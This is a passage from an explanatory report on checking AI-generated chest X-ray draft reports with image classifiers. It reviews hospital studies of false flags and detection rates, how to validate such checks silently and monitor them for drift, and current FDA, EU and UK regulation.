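| Missed finding that the draft leaves out | If on the list | No | No | No | No | If another section mentions it |
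| Wrong side or place | No | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes | If the draft contradicts itself |
| Wrong severity or size | No | No | Not tested | Rarely | Yes | If the draft contradicts itself |
| Wrong tube position | No | Not tested | Breathing tubes only | Rarely | Yes, but weak on tubes | If the draft contradicts itself |
| False comparison with an earlier film | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Only with a record of earlier films |
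| Wrong conclusion from correct findings | No | No | Breathing tube position only | If repeated drafts differ | Not tested | If the findings contradict it |

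## What happened when hospitals compared reports with classifiers?

Several hospitals have compared thousands of chest X-ray reports with a classifier's output, but radiologists, not AI, wrote all of those reports. The checks found missed lung nodules and pneumothoraces, but they also raised many false alarms, about 150 for every confirmed miss in one study.

No hospital appears to have published a study of a classifier check on AI-generated drafts, and Cheng and colleagues say the clinical use of RAD-LINTER still has to be evaluated. The closest study is from Northwestern Medicine, where Huang and colleagues used software to search the text of the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. The software ran in the background on 97,651 X-ray studies without alerting anyone. It raised 78 flags, about one a day, and the radiologist's final report confirmed a pneumothorax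 in 56 of them (72%).

The search caught 24 of the 33 pneumothoraces that met its criteria and had led a radiologist to contact the patient's doctors. For the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. A separate classifier might have caught some of these, but the system didn't include one. Huang and colleagues also found that radiologists issued 17 corrections after signing 11,980 reports written with drafts, and 16 after signing 11,980 written without them. The similar rates are reassuring, but they include only errors that somebody noticed.

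In another hospital study, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists edited drafts from a model called Janus-Pro-CXR. Their reading time fell from 181 to 142 seconds, and at least three of the expert raters preferred the assisted report in 52.7% of comparisons. A senior radiologist, not a classifier, checked the edited reports before the hospital issued them.

### Two Dutch hospitals

The fullest test of the comparison itself is a Dutch study, *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024). Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues checked 25,104 X-rays from a general hospital in Tilburg and a cancer centre in Amsterdam, after radiologists had signed the reports. They used a commercial product, ChestEye Quality from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, that combines an image classifier with a rule-based report labeller. It flagged only missed findings that might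 change treatment, such as nodules, consolidation, pneumothorax, rib fractures and misplaced devices. It didn't check for reported findings that the image failed to support, and the study left out bedside films, which tend to come from the sickest patients.

The software flagged 5,289 films (21.1%). A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed all of them and kept 47. Radiologists at the two hospitals then confirmed 35 of these as clinically relevant misses, or about one in every 150 flagged films and one in every 700 films overall.

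| Finding | Flags | Confirmed misses | Flags per confirmed miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule or mass | 3,869 | 25 | 155 |
| Consolidation | 1,757 | 4 | 439 |
| Pneumothorax | 169 | 6 | 28 |
| Misplaced device | 25 | 0 | none confirmed |

Some films had more than one flag. Pneumothorax flags were by far the most productive, so a hospital that wanted fewer flags could start by dropping consolidation flags.

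Most of the misses were subtle. Twelve of the 25 nodules were under a centimetre, and all six pneumothoraces were small pockets of air at the top of the lung. But small findings can matter. A radiologist had reported one film as normal in a 63-year-old with ovarian cancer, and the nodule on it turned out to be a metastasis.

#### Why so many flags were false

Some false flags were classifier mistakes, and others concerned real findings that made no difference to the patient. Vague wording in the reports also caused false flags. In a random sample of 529 flagged reports, 94 (17.8%) contained phrases such as "known extensive disease", "post-radiation effects" or "congestion". A doctor who knows the patient will understand that "known extensive disease" includes the nodules on last month's film, but a labeller that searches for nodules will mark them as not mentioned.

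Neither the software nor Oxipit's radiologist had patients' earlier films. The hospitals' radiologists rejected 12 of the 47 cases that reached them: seven because the finding wasn't clearly there, three because it was old and unchanged, and two because it wasn't clinically relevant.

#### The three-second review

Oxipit's radiologist reviewed all 5,289 flags in under five hours, at about three seconds each. That is less than nine minutes of reviewing for each confirmed miss, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a metastasis. The reviewer worked in batches, with heat maps showing where to look, and could dismiss most cases instantly. A radiologist who has to interrupt other work for each flag would probably need longer.

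The arrangement also gave the vendor a lot of influence over the result. Oxipit's chief medical officer was one of the paper's authors, and its employee decided which flags the hospitals would look at. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 cases that this reviewer dismissed. If 1% of those dismissals were mistakes, the reviewer discarded about 52 real misses, more than the 47 that went forward.

No one reviewed the 19,815 films without a flag, so the check's detection rate is unknown. If one in 1,000 of those films had a relevant miss, the check caught 35 of about 55, or 64%. If one in 100 did, it caught 35 of about 233, or 15%. Topff and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists disagreed on 1% to 3% of ordinary cases, so 15% can't be ruled out, although many such disagreements would be too minor to count here. Reading a random sample of the unflagged films would have narrowed the range.

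### How the choice of cases changes the yield

Other studies found far more misses than this, or almost none, largely because the researchers chose different reports to check.

In *Artificial intelligence system for identification of false-negative interpretations in chest radiographs*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2022) ran a commercial AI system on the 4,208 films that radiologists at one hospital had read as normal in March 2020. The system correctly flagged an overlooked abnormality on 2.4% of the films and wrongly flagged another 14.0%. About one flag in seven was correct, a much higher share than in the Dutch study.

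Starting with normal reports removes one source of false flags, because a normal report contains no "known extensive disease" for a labeller to misclassify. The definition of a miss also matters. Topff and colleagues counted a finding as missed only if leaving it out could harm the patient, and they think this strict definition and their inclusion of all reports explain most of the difference.

In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023) ran IBM software on nearly 9,900 chest X-rays from an NHS trust in the West Midlands, looking only for pneumothorax and rib fractures. The developers had set the image classifier to a specificity of 98%, which lowered its sensitivity to 65% for pneumothorax and 50% for fractures. Two senior radiologists reviewed each flag, and a third settled disagreements.

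| Reports checked | Share of films flagged | Flags that were right | Confirmed misses per 1,000 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Dutch hospitals, all reports | 21.1% | 35 of 5,289 | 1.4 |
| One hospital, normal reports only | 16.4% | about 1 in 7 | 24 |
| NHS trust, pneumothorax | 0.3% | 0 of 33 | 0 |
| NHS trust, rib fractures | 0.4% | 2 of 36 | 0.2 |

The strict setting produced very few flags, but there was also little to find. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the pneumothorax result to the patients, who were enrolled as outpatients and rarely had the condition. This is the base-rate problem from the earlier worked example, and a strict threshold only partly solves it.

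The results don't support the paper's conclusion that the trust's radiologists missed far fewer findings than the 3% to 5% that researchers usually estimate. A classifier with 50% sensitivity will overlook many of the fractures that radiologists overlooked, and nobody searched the unflagged films for the rest. The usual estimate also covers all kinds of findings together, rather than one kind at a time. IBM sponsored the study, and several of its authors worked for the business that now owns the software.

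The same project also checked CT scans, where a weak labeller caused most of the flags for lung nodules. Of 109 flags, 65 arose because the labeller didn't recognise the radiologist's wording. Radiologists had written "lesions" or "pulmonary metastases" instead of "nodules".

#### Detection rates of 96%, 53% and 27%

The choice of cases has just as large an effect on detection rates. Three studies ran chest X-ray software from one company, Qure.ai, on films where radiologists had missed something:

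| How the researchers identified the misses | Share the software detected |
|---|---|
| The hospital had already corrected the report | 96% |
| Two thoracic radiologists re-read films reported as normal | 53% |
| The patient turned out to have lung cancer years later | 27% |

Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022) reported the first figure in *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*. They began with 3,469 reports that American radiologists had amended after signing, and kept 279 in which the original had missed a finding or put it on the wrong side. They dropped corrections about anything the software couldn't assess, including tubes and devices. Somebody had noticed all of these errors, so they were probably more obvious than the average miss. The study included no uncorrected reports, so we can't tell from it how many false flags a hospital would get.

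The second figure comes from *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues, 2022), in which, unlike in the Dutch study, radiologists re-read every film, flagged or not. The 2,407 films came from eight sites in India and the United States, and all had normal reports. Without seeing the AI results, the two readers found something missing from the reports of 342 films (14%). The 53% is rough because the paper's counts are inconsistent. It is based on 131 missed findings, but the paper gives 410 elsewhere, and the number described as clinically important is 312 in one place and 273 in another.

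In that study, the software was little better than guessing at detecting clinically important nodules, with an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.71 for calcified nodules, which are usually harmless.

The third figure comes from ITN (2026), the trade magazine Imaging Technology News. Researchers reviewed X-rays taken more than three years earlier for unrelated reasons, before anyone suspected cancer. Some of the tumours may not have been visible yet, so it may have been impossible to find them all. The products and findings also differed somewhat between the three studies. Even so, a hospital that read only the first study would expect the software to catch nearly every miss, when it would actually catch far fewer.

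### Second readings in 2025 and 2026

The largest comparison so far was a by-product of a randomised trial. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving suspicious films to the front of the queue would speed up lung cancer diagnosis at five NHS trusts, and found that it didn't. They also compared the AI's findings with the radiology reports for all 93,326 films, which general practitioners had requested.

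The report and the classifier disagreed on 28,261 films (30.3%), and experienced reporters reviewed 26,505 of these. According to the abstract, the reporters found something that needed action in 6,750 cases, but the paper's table supports 4,994, or 19% of the films reviewed. The abstract's figure seems to include the 1,756 films that nobody reviewed.

Even 4,994 isn't a count of report errors, because a film entered the review if the AI and the report disagreed about anything. A reviewer might therefore recommend a CT scan for a tumour that the report had already described. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite mistakes by the original reporters, although they haven't finished analysing them.

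These disagreements also differ from those in the Dutch study because the reporters could look at the AI's marks while they wrote. In many cases they had presumably considered a mark and rejected it. They were often right to do so. Among the reviewed films, the AI marked a pneumothorax 458 times, and reviewers confirmed 11 of those marks.

The trial followed patients to find out who developed cancer, which partly substitutes for a detection rate. Of the 558 patients with a diagnosis, 86 had a report with no abnormality, and the AI had marked something on the X-rays of 53 of them (62%). The AI could have marked an enlarged heart rather than the tumour, so this doesn't prove that it found 53 missed cancers. Still, a second look would be most likely to help these patients, who waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the report and the AI result were abnormal.

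False flags will probably remain common in screening, where most people are healthy. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three AI products with human first readers. The products made 0.065 to 0.147 false detections per film and the human readers made 0.002, so most disagreements about healthy people will be software errors.

Two recent CT studies suggest that the number of things a check compares greatly affects its results. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared the number, size and location of nodules found by AI with those in the original reports. They differed on 546 of 650 scans, and a thoracic radiologist favored the original report in all but two of those cases. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* tested software that looked only for blood clots in the lungs on scans of the heart. Its results differed from the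 reports on 17 of 1,534 scans. Ten of those were clots that the radiologists had missed, two were labeller errors, and five were false alarms by the AI. A second check is well suited to serious findings that the reader wasn't looking for.

### If drafts contain more errors

The Dutch yield would improve if the reports had contained more errors, as many generated drafts do. To estimate by how much, suppose relevant misses are k times as common in drafts as in the Dutch radiologists' reports. Suppose also that the check catches the same share of them and raises the same 5,254 false flags. Then

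share of flags that are right = 35k / (35k + 5,254)

The value of k varies across the reader studies described at the start. Sharma and colleagues' figures for MAIRA-X give a k of about 1.5, or about 2.5 after senior review. Lim and colleagues' figures give values from 0.4 for AIRead to 3.1 for Lingshu.

| Errors in drafts, relative to radiologists' reports | Confirmed misses in 25,104 films | Flags per confirmed miss |
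|---|---|---|
| 0.4 times (AIRead) | 14 | 376 |
| Equal | 35 | 151 |
| 1.5 times (MAIRA-X, first count) | 53 | 101 |
| 2.5 times (MAIRA-X, after senior review) | 88 | 61 |
| 3.1 times (Lingshu) | 109 | 49 |
| 10 times (invented) | 350 | 16 |

If drafts had 2.5 times as many errors, the check would still raise 60 false flags for each real miss. It would find more real misses, which may be enough to justify it, but reviewing the flags would take about as much work. Reducing false flags would help far more. With 88 real misses, cutting false flags by 85% would make one flag in ten correct. Checking only for pneumothorax would come close to that by itself, with about one flag in 12 correct.

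These assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. The ratios cover all serious errors, and the ratio for missed findings alone may differ. If correlated errors halved the share of errors that the check catches, drafts with 2.5 times as many errors would produce 44 confirmed misses, or one for every 121 flags, which is only slightly better than the Dutch result.

On the other hand, a generated draft is less likely to contain a phrase like "known extensive disease", so a labeller might raise fewer false flags. A check on drafts could also flag unsupported findings. The Dutch software ignored these, but they gave the more reliable flags in the pneumothorax example.

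### What reviewers do with flags

At the Dutch rates, a radiologist who read 100 films a day would get 21 flags a day and a confirmed miss about every seven working days. After many false flags, reviewers would probably check new ones less carefully, which researchers call alert fatigue. Woznitza and colleagues name it as one reason why NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technology, hasn't recommended any AI product for chest X-rays. Reporters in their trial said they dismissed most false alarms quickly, which keeps the workload down but can also lead them to dismiss a real finding. None of these hospital studies measured whether reviewers became less careful over time.

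There is better evidence that radiologists reject flags that are right. Hwang and colleagues returned the flagged films to the radiologists who had originally called them normal. Judged against a majority vote of three thoracic radiologists, these are the approximate results:

| | AI flags | Abnormalities the radiologists then reported |
|---|---|---|
| Real abnormality | 103 | 50 |
| No relevant abnormality | 591 | 41 |

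The radiologists rejected over 90% of the false flags, but also about half of the correct ones. When they did change their minds, they introduced almost as many errors as they corrected. Hwang and colleagues calculated that the exercise was worthwhile if the harm from a false alarm was no more than about 1.25 times the benefit of catching an abnormality. This condition probably holds for an early cancer. It is less clear for a pneumothorax, since *Navigating the Spectrum* points out that a false finding could lead a doctor to insert a chest tube unnecessarily.

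*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* found similar reluctance in a study of bone X-rays, where radiologists could choose to consult an AI tool. Of 567 fractures, the AI marked 57 that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the AI missed. In some of the 57 cases, nobody may have looked at the AI's output, which would suggest a problem of habit rather than trust.

The opposite problem, over-reliance, arises when no flag appears, though there is less evidence for it. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* describes a physician who correctly marked a cancer, then withdrew the mark because the AI had found nothing. Other physicians in the study added marks for cancers that the AI had pointed out.

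In the NHS trial, 33 patients with lung cancer had a normal report and a normal AI result, and they waited longest for a diagnosis, a median of 177 days. The normal AI result may have reassured the reporters, or the tumours may not have been visible on the X-rays. In another 22 patients, the reporter described an abnormality even though the AI had found none.

*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites research by Bernstein and colleagues suggesting that radiologists are less swayed by wrong AI results if they have learned to expect both false alarms and misses. The timing of the check also matters. The Dutch software ran after the radiologist had signed the report, so the absence of an alert couldn't influence the first reading. A check on generated drafts has to run earlier, when the radiologist may have a fluent draft that reports no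 pneumothorax and a second AI system that hasn't flagged one. Holding back the classifier's result until the radiologist has read the film would remove some of the pressure to agree.

Radiologists may find it easier to correct a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. If chest radiologists behave the same way, they will be more willing to correct a bad draft report, but they may be just as willing to dismiss a classifier's correct flag on that draft.

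## How should a hospital test such a check before relying on it?

Flag precision and detection rate vary with the patients and the software, so a hospital should measure them on its own films. It can do this without risk to patients by running the software silently, so that radiologists report as usual and nobody involved in care sees the drafts or flags.

### Judging the drafts

Radiologists then compare the drafts with the films. They need to judge the flagged drafts and a random sample of drafts that passed. The Dutch study skipped the second group, so its detection rate is unknown. The hospital should mix the two groups and hide the flags, scores and heat maps, because a reader who knows a draft was flagged will search harder for an error. Two radiologists should judge each draft independently, with a third to settle disagreements, which were common in the Mayo study.

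Existing labels aren't accurate enough to save this time. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Puche-Sarmiento, 2026) compared the cardiomegaly labels in MIMIC-CXR with radiologists' readings of the images, and the labels identified only 1% of the hearts that the radiologists confirmed as enlarged. Automatic grading of the drafts isn't accurate enough either. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used software to label generated statements against radiologists' reports, its labels matched those of each of two radiologists on about 81% of the statements. Software that disagrees with radiologists on about 19% of statements is no use for finding errors when only 2% of drafts contain one.

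For each error, the readers record the finding, the kind of error and whether it could change the patient's care, using definitions they agreed in advance. An error should count as caught only if the flag names the right finding. Otherwise, a missed pneumothorax would count as caught even if the check had flagged the draft only for a slightly large heart.

Readers should also record errors that the check can't detect, such as an effusion reported on the wrong side. The hospital can then calculate one detection rate for errors involving findings the classifier covers and another for all clinically important errors. The second rate will be lower, and it matters more to a radiologist deciding how carefully to read a draft that passed the check. The hospital should set its thresholds on separate films before the test, and report results by patient group where there are enough cases.

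### How many drafts to read

Suppose the check runs on 10,000 drafts and flags 2,000. Radiologists read all the flagged drafts and 500 of the others, chosen at random.

| | Drafts | Drafts read | Drafts found to contain an error | Estimated drafts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Passed | 8,000 | 500 | 10 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,500 | 410 | 560 |

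Flag precision is 400 in 2,000, or 20%. Ten errors in 500 passed drafts is 2%, which implies about 160 among all 8,000. The check therefore caught about 400 of 560 wrong drafts, or 71%. (Dividing 400 by the 410 that the readers actually found would give a wildly flattering 98%.)

The 71% detection rate is quite uncertain because it depends on only ten errors. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, puts the error rate among passed drafts between 1.1% and 3.6%. That range corresponds to between 87 and 291 missed wrong drafts and a detection rate between 58% and 82%.

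Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the passed drafts, yet the readers spent four fifths of their time on flagged ones. If they had read 500 flagged drafts and 2,000 passed ones, and found errors at the same rates, the same amount of work would have narrowed the range to about 64–78%.

Mistakes by the readers can also distort the result. If they wrongly faulted 1% of the correct drafts, they would add about 16 false errors to the flagged group and 78 to the passed group, and the detection rate would appear to be 64%. Repeated films of the same patient can also mislead, because ten drafts with the same mistake about one patient are much weaker evidence than ten separate mistakes. Using one film per patient avoids this.

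#### Finding no errors at all

If the readers find no errors in a random sample of 300 passed drafts, the hospital can rule out only error rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. If 1% of passed drafts were wrong, which would be 80 drafts in this example, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after finding no errors in n drafts is 3/n, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 drafts.

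For a rare and dangerous finding, a limit of 1% is far too high. In the earlier pneumothorax example, a classifier with independent errors let through 9 missed pneumothoraces in 10,000 films, while one with correlated errors let through 30. A random sample of 300 passed drafts would contain no missed pneumothoraces 75% of the time with the first classifier and 38% of the time with the second, so a clean sample would barely help distinguish the two.

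Reading more of the drafts that are likely to be wrong is more efficient. For example, radiologists could read every passed draft that doesn't report a pneumothorax when the signed report describes one, or when the patient had a chest drain inserted that day. They would still read a random sample of the rest, since that is where they would find pneumothoraces that the original radiologist also missed. The hospital then estimates the total for each group and adds the results:

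estimated errors that passed = sum over groups of (drafts in the group × errors found ÷ drafts read)

### Measuring shared errors

The same judgements can show how often the draft and the classifier are wrong together. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (October 2026), Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser propose measuring this kind of overlap with a "paired-error audit", which they designed for clinicians who work with language models. The proposal is conceptual. They haven't run the audit in a hospital, and they know of no published example of its central step.

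The method is easy to apply to a generator and a classifier. Locked versions of both process the same films, and radiologists determine which was right about each finding. Every film then falls into one of four groups. The counts below come from the worked example, assuming a single finding, a perfect labeller and no deferrals.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft right | 7,840 correct passes | 1,600 false flags |
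| Draft wrong | 400 errors caught | 160 errors that pass |

The draft is wrong on 5.6% of films and the classifier on 17.6%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 5.6% × 17.6%, or about 99 films in 10,000. The estimate of 160 is 1.6 times that, but it comes from only ten errors, so the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 2.2.

Amoei and colleagues suggest setting a limit in advance, such as 1.2 times as many shared errors as independence predicts, and rejecting any pair that exceeds it. If the range includes the limit, as it does here, the hospital has to judge more cases or restrict how it uses the tool. The number of cases needed could be very large. At the error rates in their example, a pair with truly independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

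Few hospitals could judge 20,000 films. A limit on the number of clinically important errors that the check misses may be more useful, because two very accurate systems can share more errors than chance predicts and still be safe. The four counts are worth collecting either way, especially if the hospital also records what the labeller extracted, so that it can trace each false flag to the labeller or the classifier.

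Results for films with and without a pneumothorax need separate tables. Most films don't show one and are easy for both systems, so a combined table would show little about how often both miss a real pneumothorax. To measure how often that happens, the hospital can run both systems on old films with a confirmed pneumothorax, leaving out any that either developer used for training. If the generator misses 30% of them, 300 such films would provide about 90 misses for testing the classifier. The hospital can't use these films to estimate flag precision, which depends on the normal mix of patients. The test will also be too easy if the hospital finds the films by searching old reports, because that leaves out the pneumothoraces that radiologists missed.

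A silent test can't show how radiologists will respond to flags, so Amoei and colleagues recommend a second audit with clinicians using the tool. They cite a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of AI training. For a report check, the second audit would compare signed reports written with and without the flags. It should count both the errors radiologists fixed and the correct findings they deleted because of a false flag.

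### Five networks checking a commercial product

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford tested a similar design on FDA-cleared software whose inner workings they couldn't examine. The software detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. They trained five neural networks to do the same task, using 18,370 scans from a public competition, and counted how many agreed with the software on each new scan. They call this an ensembled monitoring model.

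These are the results for 2,919 scans from their own institution:

| Networks that agreed with the product | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| Four or fewer | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

The product was four times as likely to be wrong when at least one of the five networks disagreed with it. But all five agreed with 138 of its 592 errors (23%). The paper describes these as 4% of cases, which sounds more reassuring because it is a share of all scans, though 138 of 2,919 is closer to 5%. The paper's counts also imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and that all five networks missed 117 of the same bleeds. Most errors shared by all six systems involved very subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed.

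In practice, the researchers would flag fewer scans than the table suggests. When the product reported a bleed, they flagged the scan if at most two of the five networks agreed. When it reported no bleed, they flagged the scan only if all five disagreed. They estimated the benefit by assuming radiologists would correct every flagged error. For negative results in a group where 30% of patients had a bleed, accuracy rose by 3.4% in relative terms, and 1.1% of cases got an unnecessary review. Where 5% had a bleed, accuracy rose by 0.41%, and 1.4% of cases got an unnecessary review. Flags on positive results did much better, as in the pneumothorax example. They raised accuracy by 4.7% to 38%, and fewer than 1% of cases got an unnecessary review.

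A hospital could copy several parts of this design without the vendor's cooperation. The number of networks that agree is more informative than a yes or no from one classifier. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five networks and the first 10,000 or so training scans. For their test of an open-source model, Fang and colleagues trained the model and the five networks on separate halves of the data. A hospital should look for the same separation between the training data for its generator and its classifier, although vendors may not disclose enough to confirm it.

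These figures don't apply to draft reports. The product gave a yes-or-no answer to one question, so there was no text for a labeller to misread and no long list of findings it could omit. A report check would need networks trained on every finding it covers. Also, 45% of the scans showed a bleed, compared with about 17% in the hospital's normal work. Nobody has shown what radiologists would do with the flags.

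### Monitoring after launch

Once the check is in use, the hospital can track the share of drafts flagged, which requires no extra reading. This share will vary somewhat by chance. With 200 drafts a day and a true flag rate of 20%, the number flagged each day will usually fall between 29 and 51. Over a month of 6,000 drafts, the rate should stay between about 19% and 21%, so a monthly rate of 25% would mean something had changed.

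The flag rate can't show what changed, though, and it can stay the same while the check gets worse. In the worked example, 4% of all drafts had a correct flag and 16% had a false one. Suppose a better generator reduces correct flags to 2% of drafts, while a new X-ray machine makes the classifier less accurate and raises false flags to 18%. The flag rate is still 20%, but only one flag in ten is now right, down from one in five. A falling rate could mean either that drafts have improved or that the generator and classifier now share more errors.

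To narrow down the cause, the hospital can keep a fixed set of a few hundred films and run the whole system on them every week. If the flags on those films change by more than the generator's normal random variation, some part of the software has changed, perhaps through an unannounced update. If flags change only on new films, the cause is more likely a change in the patients, the machines or how staff take the X-rays.

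#### Drift monitors

Software can also monitor for such changes, known as drift. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for chest X-ray classifiers that works without the right answers for the films. It compares the last 30 days of films with a reference period, using the data stored with each image (such as the patient's age and the type of view), the general appearance of the images and the classifier's scores. It then combines the differences into one number.

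The researchers tested the monitor by deliberately altering a stream of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. When they added side views, which the classifier hadn't been trained on, its AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and it fell to about 0.75 when the stream contained only side views. The monitor detected both changes, but they were much cruder than most changes in a real hospital, and the researchers list the lack of real drift as a limitation.

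In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) applied an improved drift-monitoring method to 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital. The drift score rose sharply in March 2020, as the pandemic began, and stayed high until the data ended in mid-2021. Over the same period, the classifier got worse at detecting cardiomegaly but better at detecting lung opacity. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to retest the classifier, but is not by itself evidence that performance has fallen.

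The cardiomegaly result may be due to a change in how the films were taken. In the stored image data, the share taken with the beam entering from the front, which makes the heart look bigger, had risen from under 20% to over 40%. The classifier's performance on pneumothorax had varied so much before the pandemic that the researchers couldn't tell whether drift had affected it. They also scored the classifier against labels that a language model took from reports, so some of the apparent changes could reflect changes in reporting.

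After an alarm, a hospital can test the classifier, fix any problem and then use recent films as the new reference period. Merkow and colleagues showed that this brings the drift score back to normal. Resetting the reference without testing the classifier would also stop the alarm, but could leave a problem unfixed.

Neither monitor examines the text of drafts. A hospital could also count how often drafts affirm, deny or don't mention each finding. A sudden drop in how often drafts mention pneumothorax would deserve attention even if the images looked the same as before.

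Radiologists still need to read some of the drafts that pass the check, though this is a slow way to detect a problem. At an error rate of 2%, reading 100 drafts a month would turn up about two errors a month, or about 24 in a year, which is enough to put the rate between about 1.3% and 3.0%. Feedback from users can help in the meantime, although they can only report the errors they notice. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which readers can rate any AI output, and a negative rating opens a short list of possible reasons.

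### When to repeat the test

The PACS-AI platform also gives every model version a label that includes its performance, known weaknesses and the date of its last validation. No model can appear on clinical screens without this label. A report check needs a similar rule for the generator, the labeller and the classifier, because a new version of any of them can change flag precision and detection rate.

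A new generator needs the most testing. Its drafts contain different errors, so radiologists have to judge a fresh sample. Amoei and colleagues point out that a model can improve overall while its remaining errors shift to cases where the model it is paired with also fails, so better average accuracy isn't enough. A new generator may also use phrases that the labeller misclassifies.

Testing a new labeller or classifier takes much less work, because the radiologists' judgements of the same films and drafts still apply. The hospital only has to run the new version on those drafts. It must then weight the results so that, in the worked example, each of the 500 passed drafts counts as 16 and each flagged draft counts as one. The hospital should also keep these drafts away from the vendor, because a developer who tunes the software on them will make its next test results misleadingly good.

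Hospitals can't retest after an update they don't know about, so the purchase contract should require notice of every new version. It should also give the hospital access to logs and the right to run silent tests, as Amoei and colleagues recommend.

### What regulators require

Regulators in the United States, the EU and the UK don't appear to have set a minimum detection rate for report checks or specified how many drafts hospitals must review. Most of their rules on monitoring apply to manufacturers.

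The main US guidance on monitoring AI devices is still a draft. The FDA published it in January 2025, with a notice that it was not ready for implementation (Federal Register, 2025). In October 2026, the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months, along with writing a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

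An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 gives some idea of what the generative AI guidance might include. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists three possible kinds of monitoring: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for drift. The discussion paper also covers "shadow deployment" before approval, which is the same idea as a silent test. In the paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers, hospitals and others should divide the work of monitoring, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

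Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has been reluctant to make that trade in practice, and that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not draft guidance, and it currently creates no obligations.

A hospital may need to retest the check when it receives a new version of the generator or classifier, because the FDA could have allowed the update without reviewing it separately. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers can include a plan for future changes when they apply to market a device. They can then make those changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective.

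In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor how their devices perform after sale and to report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for hospitals that use high-risk AI, including monitoring it as the manufacturer instructs and keeping its logs for at least six months. For medical devices, these added duties were due to start in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

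Great Britain has required manufacturers to follow more detailed surveillance rules since June 2025. Rules designed for generative AI are still under discussion there too. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators discussed their plans at a conference in Boston in October 2026.
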